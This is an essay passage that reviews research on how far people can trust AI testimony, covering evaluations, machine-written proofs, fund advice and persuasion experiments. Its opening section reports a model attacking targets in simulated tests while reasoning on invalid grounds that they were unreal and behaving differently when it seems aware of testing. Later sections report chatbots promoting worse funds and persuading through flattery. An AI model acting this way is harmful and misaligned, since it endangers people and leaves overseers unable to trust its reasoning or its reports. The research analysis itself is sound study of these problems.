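Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then studied the model in simulated versions of the test. It often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. While carrying out the task, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

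The model's testimony that an attack would hurt a real person was true, but it was poor evidence that the model would hold back. People, too, can sincerely say that smoking is bad for them and then light a cigarette. The invalid grounds create a further difficulty for an overseer who reads a model's reasoning to predict its behaviour, because in this case the reasoning made the attack look harmless.

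Newer Claude models attacked less often, and AISI found that they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the decline in attacks. An overseer can expect better behaviour in real use only if training explains it.

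Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. That seems right, particularly when the model has such poor grounds for the belief, because it could make the same mistake outside a test.

### Taking a proof on trust

Mathematics is unusual because a hearer can sometimes check a claim without trusting the speaker at all. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

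A reader who has the code can run the checker instead of trusting the model that the proof is correct. She then only has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem she wanted. A specialist can work through the arguments in the other papers. But for an engineer who wants to use a result and can't follow the proof, the paper is in effect bare testimony.

Claims to have solved hard problems deserve some initial suspicion because most attempts fail. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If it had solved 372 of them and wrongly announced success on one in ten of its failures, about half of its announcements would have been false. Three withdrawals out of 722 suggest that the posted papers were far more reliable than that.

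At that rate of error, the engineer should pay for a check only if relying on a false result would cost her more than about 240 times as much as the check. The withdrawals cover only mistakes found within a day, so she might use a lower multiple for papers without code. She can take the model's word if she is merely curious, but not if she is relying on the result for a bridge. Where the code exists, a check costs so little that she hardly needs to calculate whether it is worthwhile.

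### Following the chatbot's choice of fund

People who can check advice often don't. In an experiment by Greubel and colleagues, two funds tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees. One charged 2 units on each purchase and 9 per cent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 per cent. However the index moved, the first was better for anyone investing up to 66 units a period, and the second for anyone investing more. Investors chose their amount before they saw the exact fees, and most then discussed the funds with an adviser.

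| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64% |
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% | 61% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% | 63% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% | 64% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% | 60% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by about 24 percentage points or cut it by about 29, depending on which fund it promoted. The researchers chose that fund at random, so the two effects roughly cancelled out, and investors overall did no better than they would have done alone. The 3,700 participants included 300 investors without advice and 600 in each of the next three groups. Only 200 investors had a professional adviser, so the estimate in the last row is less certain.

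The investors who followed the neutral chatbot acted reasonably. Nobody had told them that it was promoting anything. An investor who is right 64 per cent of the time should follow an independent adviser who disagrees with her if she thinks the adviser is right more often than that. A chatbot that is right 99 per cent of the time when neutral, and otherwise promotes a fund at random, is right more than 64 per cent of the time if there is more than a 28 per cent chance that it is neutral.

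Investors' reliance on the bank's chatbot is harder to justify. The researchers told them that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but did not say which fund would earn it. This should have made an instrumentally rational investor less willing to follow the chatbot or more willing to check it, but it made no significant difference.

Checking took two multiplications. Someone investing 100 units a period could compare 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 with 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 and choose the second fund. But choosing the worse fund in the experiment cost an investor no more than about 9 pence on average. That gave her very little reason to check, and a person who values her time might sensibly take anyone's word instead. A real savings plan has similar fees and far more money at stake, and the experiment doesn't show how many people would do the calculation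 then.

Advice did the most harm to the investors who were most likely to choose correctly without it. Among those who put in at least 67 units, 88 per cent chose correctly without advice, but only 48 per cent did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Among those who put in less, only 28 per cent chose correctly without advice, and between 74 and 86 per cent did when a chatbot promoted the better fund. An investor who knew which group she was in could have used the advice well, but she would nearly have had to solve the problem herself to know that.

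### Learning from a bad record

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to ignore an adviser that is always wrong. In their third experiment, 420 students first answered 30 two-choice questions. An AI assistant then advised each student on five of them. On the first four, it was either right every time or wrong every time. The student had confidently answered two of these four correctly and two incorrectly. On the fifth, which the student had also confidently answered correctly, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

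Half of the design directly tests bare testimony. Some students talked with the assistant, while others saw only a line stating which answer was correct. Only some students learned the true answer after each question. The table gives the share who adopted the assistant's wrong answer to the fifth question.

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, true answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
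| Conversation, true answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Bare assertion, true answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Bare assertion, true answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the true answers distinguished good assistants from bad ones. The others did not, and the difference between 38 and 48 per cent may be due to chance. Without the answers, they had little to go on except their own knowledge, and their average score on similar questions was about half.

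Suppose a rational hearer starts with no idea how accurate the assistant is. If she then sees it get four answers out of four right, she should expect it to be right five times in six, so its next assertion has a likelihood ratio of 5. She should switch to its answer unless she is more than 83 per cent sure of her own. The students had first reported far more confidence than that, but they had just learned that two of their four confident answers were wrong. By this standard, the 25 per cent who accepted a reliable assistant's bare assertion seems too low, although some of the others may have remembered good grounds for their answer.

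An assistant that has been wrong four times out of four has a ratio of one fifth. When there are only two possible answers, its advice is still useful, because its support for one answer is evidence for the other. People did not use it that way in the first experiment, where the last question was one that students had felt unsure about. After the assistant had given four wrong answers in a row, with the truth revealed each time, 61 per cent still switched from their own answer to the assistant's. A rational hearer going by the record alone would have kept their own answer.

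The students in that experiment also couldn't tell whether the assistant was wrong by mistake or on purpose. On a seven-point scale of likelihood, they rated honest error 5.7 and deliberate deception 5.9. The difference would matter to an overseer, because an ignorant assistant may improve on easier questions, while a deceptive one may lie only on important questions.

The assistant that was right four times and then wrong behaved like Sobel's patient enemy, who could deceive even a perfectly rational hearer. These students could not have known what a deceiver would have gained by lying earlier.

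### Being convinced is weak evidence

Conversation made people much more likely to accept a wrong answer. Across the third experiment, 42 per cent accepted it after a conversation with the assistant, compared with 17 per cent after a bare assertion. Being more willing to accept an answer after a conversation would be reasonable only if being persuaded were a sign that the assistant was right.

An explanation hardly helps people who know little about a question tell true answers from false ones. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, they estimated that students who had been 50 per cent confident in their own answer were only about one percentage point more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. For students who had been 90 per cent confident, the difference was about 17 points, nearly all of it from those who were right to begin with and kept their answer. Hearers gain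 something from an argument if they can judge some of its steps, but otherwise they should give a fluent explanation about as much weight as a flat assertion from the same source.

In the fourth experiment, where the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, being persuaded was slightly better evidence that an answer was true when the adviser was human. Human advisers persuaded people 65 per cent of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33 per cent when arguing for a false one, a likelihood ratio of about 2. For GPT-5 the figures were 78 and 63 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. This difference could be due to chance, but it makes sense that a clumsy advocate helps the hearer, since he does worse when his case is bad. Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success, and it has no bearing on whether an answer is right.

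Many chatbots now show what look like the steps of their reasoning. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this encourages people to treat a model as an authority, although the steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiment of their own. The argument fits the case of Mythos 5, which gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were not real.

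Lack and colleagues also cite a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to verify them. That may be sensible for most searches, because little depends on the answer, but rare checks are a weak deterrent to lying. By the innkeeper's arithmetic, if hearers check one claim in 100, a source that profits from misleading them will be honest only if it loses at least 99 times as much when caught as it gains from an undetected lie. A large company might lose that much in a public scandal, but not from an error that affects one user.

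### Sharing the reasons but not the conclusion

Many questions people bring to AI advisers have no correct answer to check the advice against. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied how people choose advisers for such questions. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. One recommended the option that best fit the person's values and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

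When asked which adviser they would consult, people chose the third 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. This preference can make sense, because an adviser who shares someone's aims but reaches a different conclusion may have noticed something she missed. One who recommends what she was going to do anyway can't improve her choice, just as meeting the alarmist was worth nothing to a walker who would keep to her route whatever he said. But the third adviser went against people's values in all eight dilemmas, so an instrumentally rational user should begin to wonder whether it was any good at working out how to achieve what she wanted.

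When people imagined giving the advisers something to do, their preference for the third adviser weakened in favour of the one that shared both their values and their conclusions. The proportion who wanted no adviser at all rose from 12 per cent for a consultation to 38 per cent for letting it act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred what people's values favoured without asking what they would have decided. But an instrumentally rational person would show the same pattern, because she can ignore a bad suggestion from an adviser she only consults, but may not get a second chance if it declines the promotion for her.
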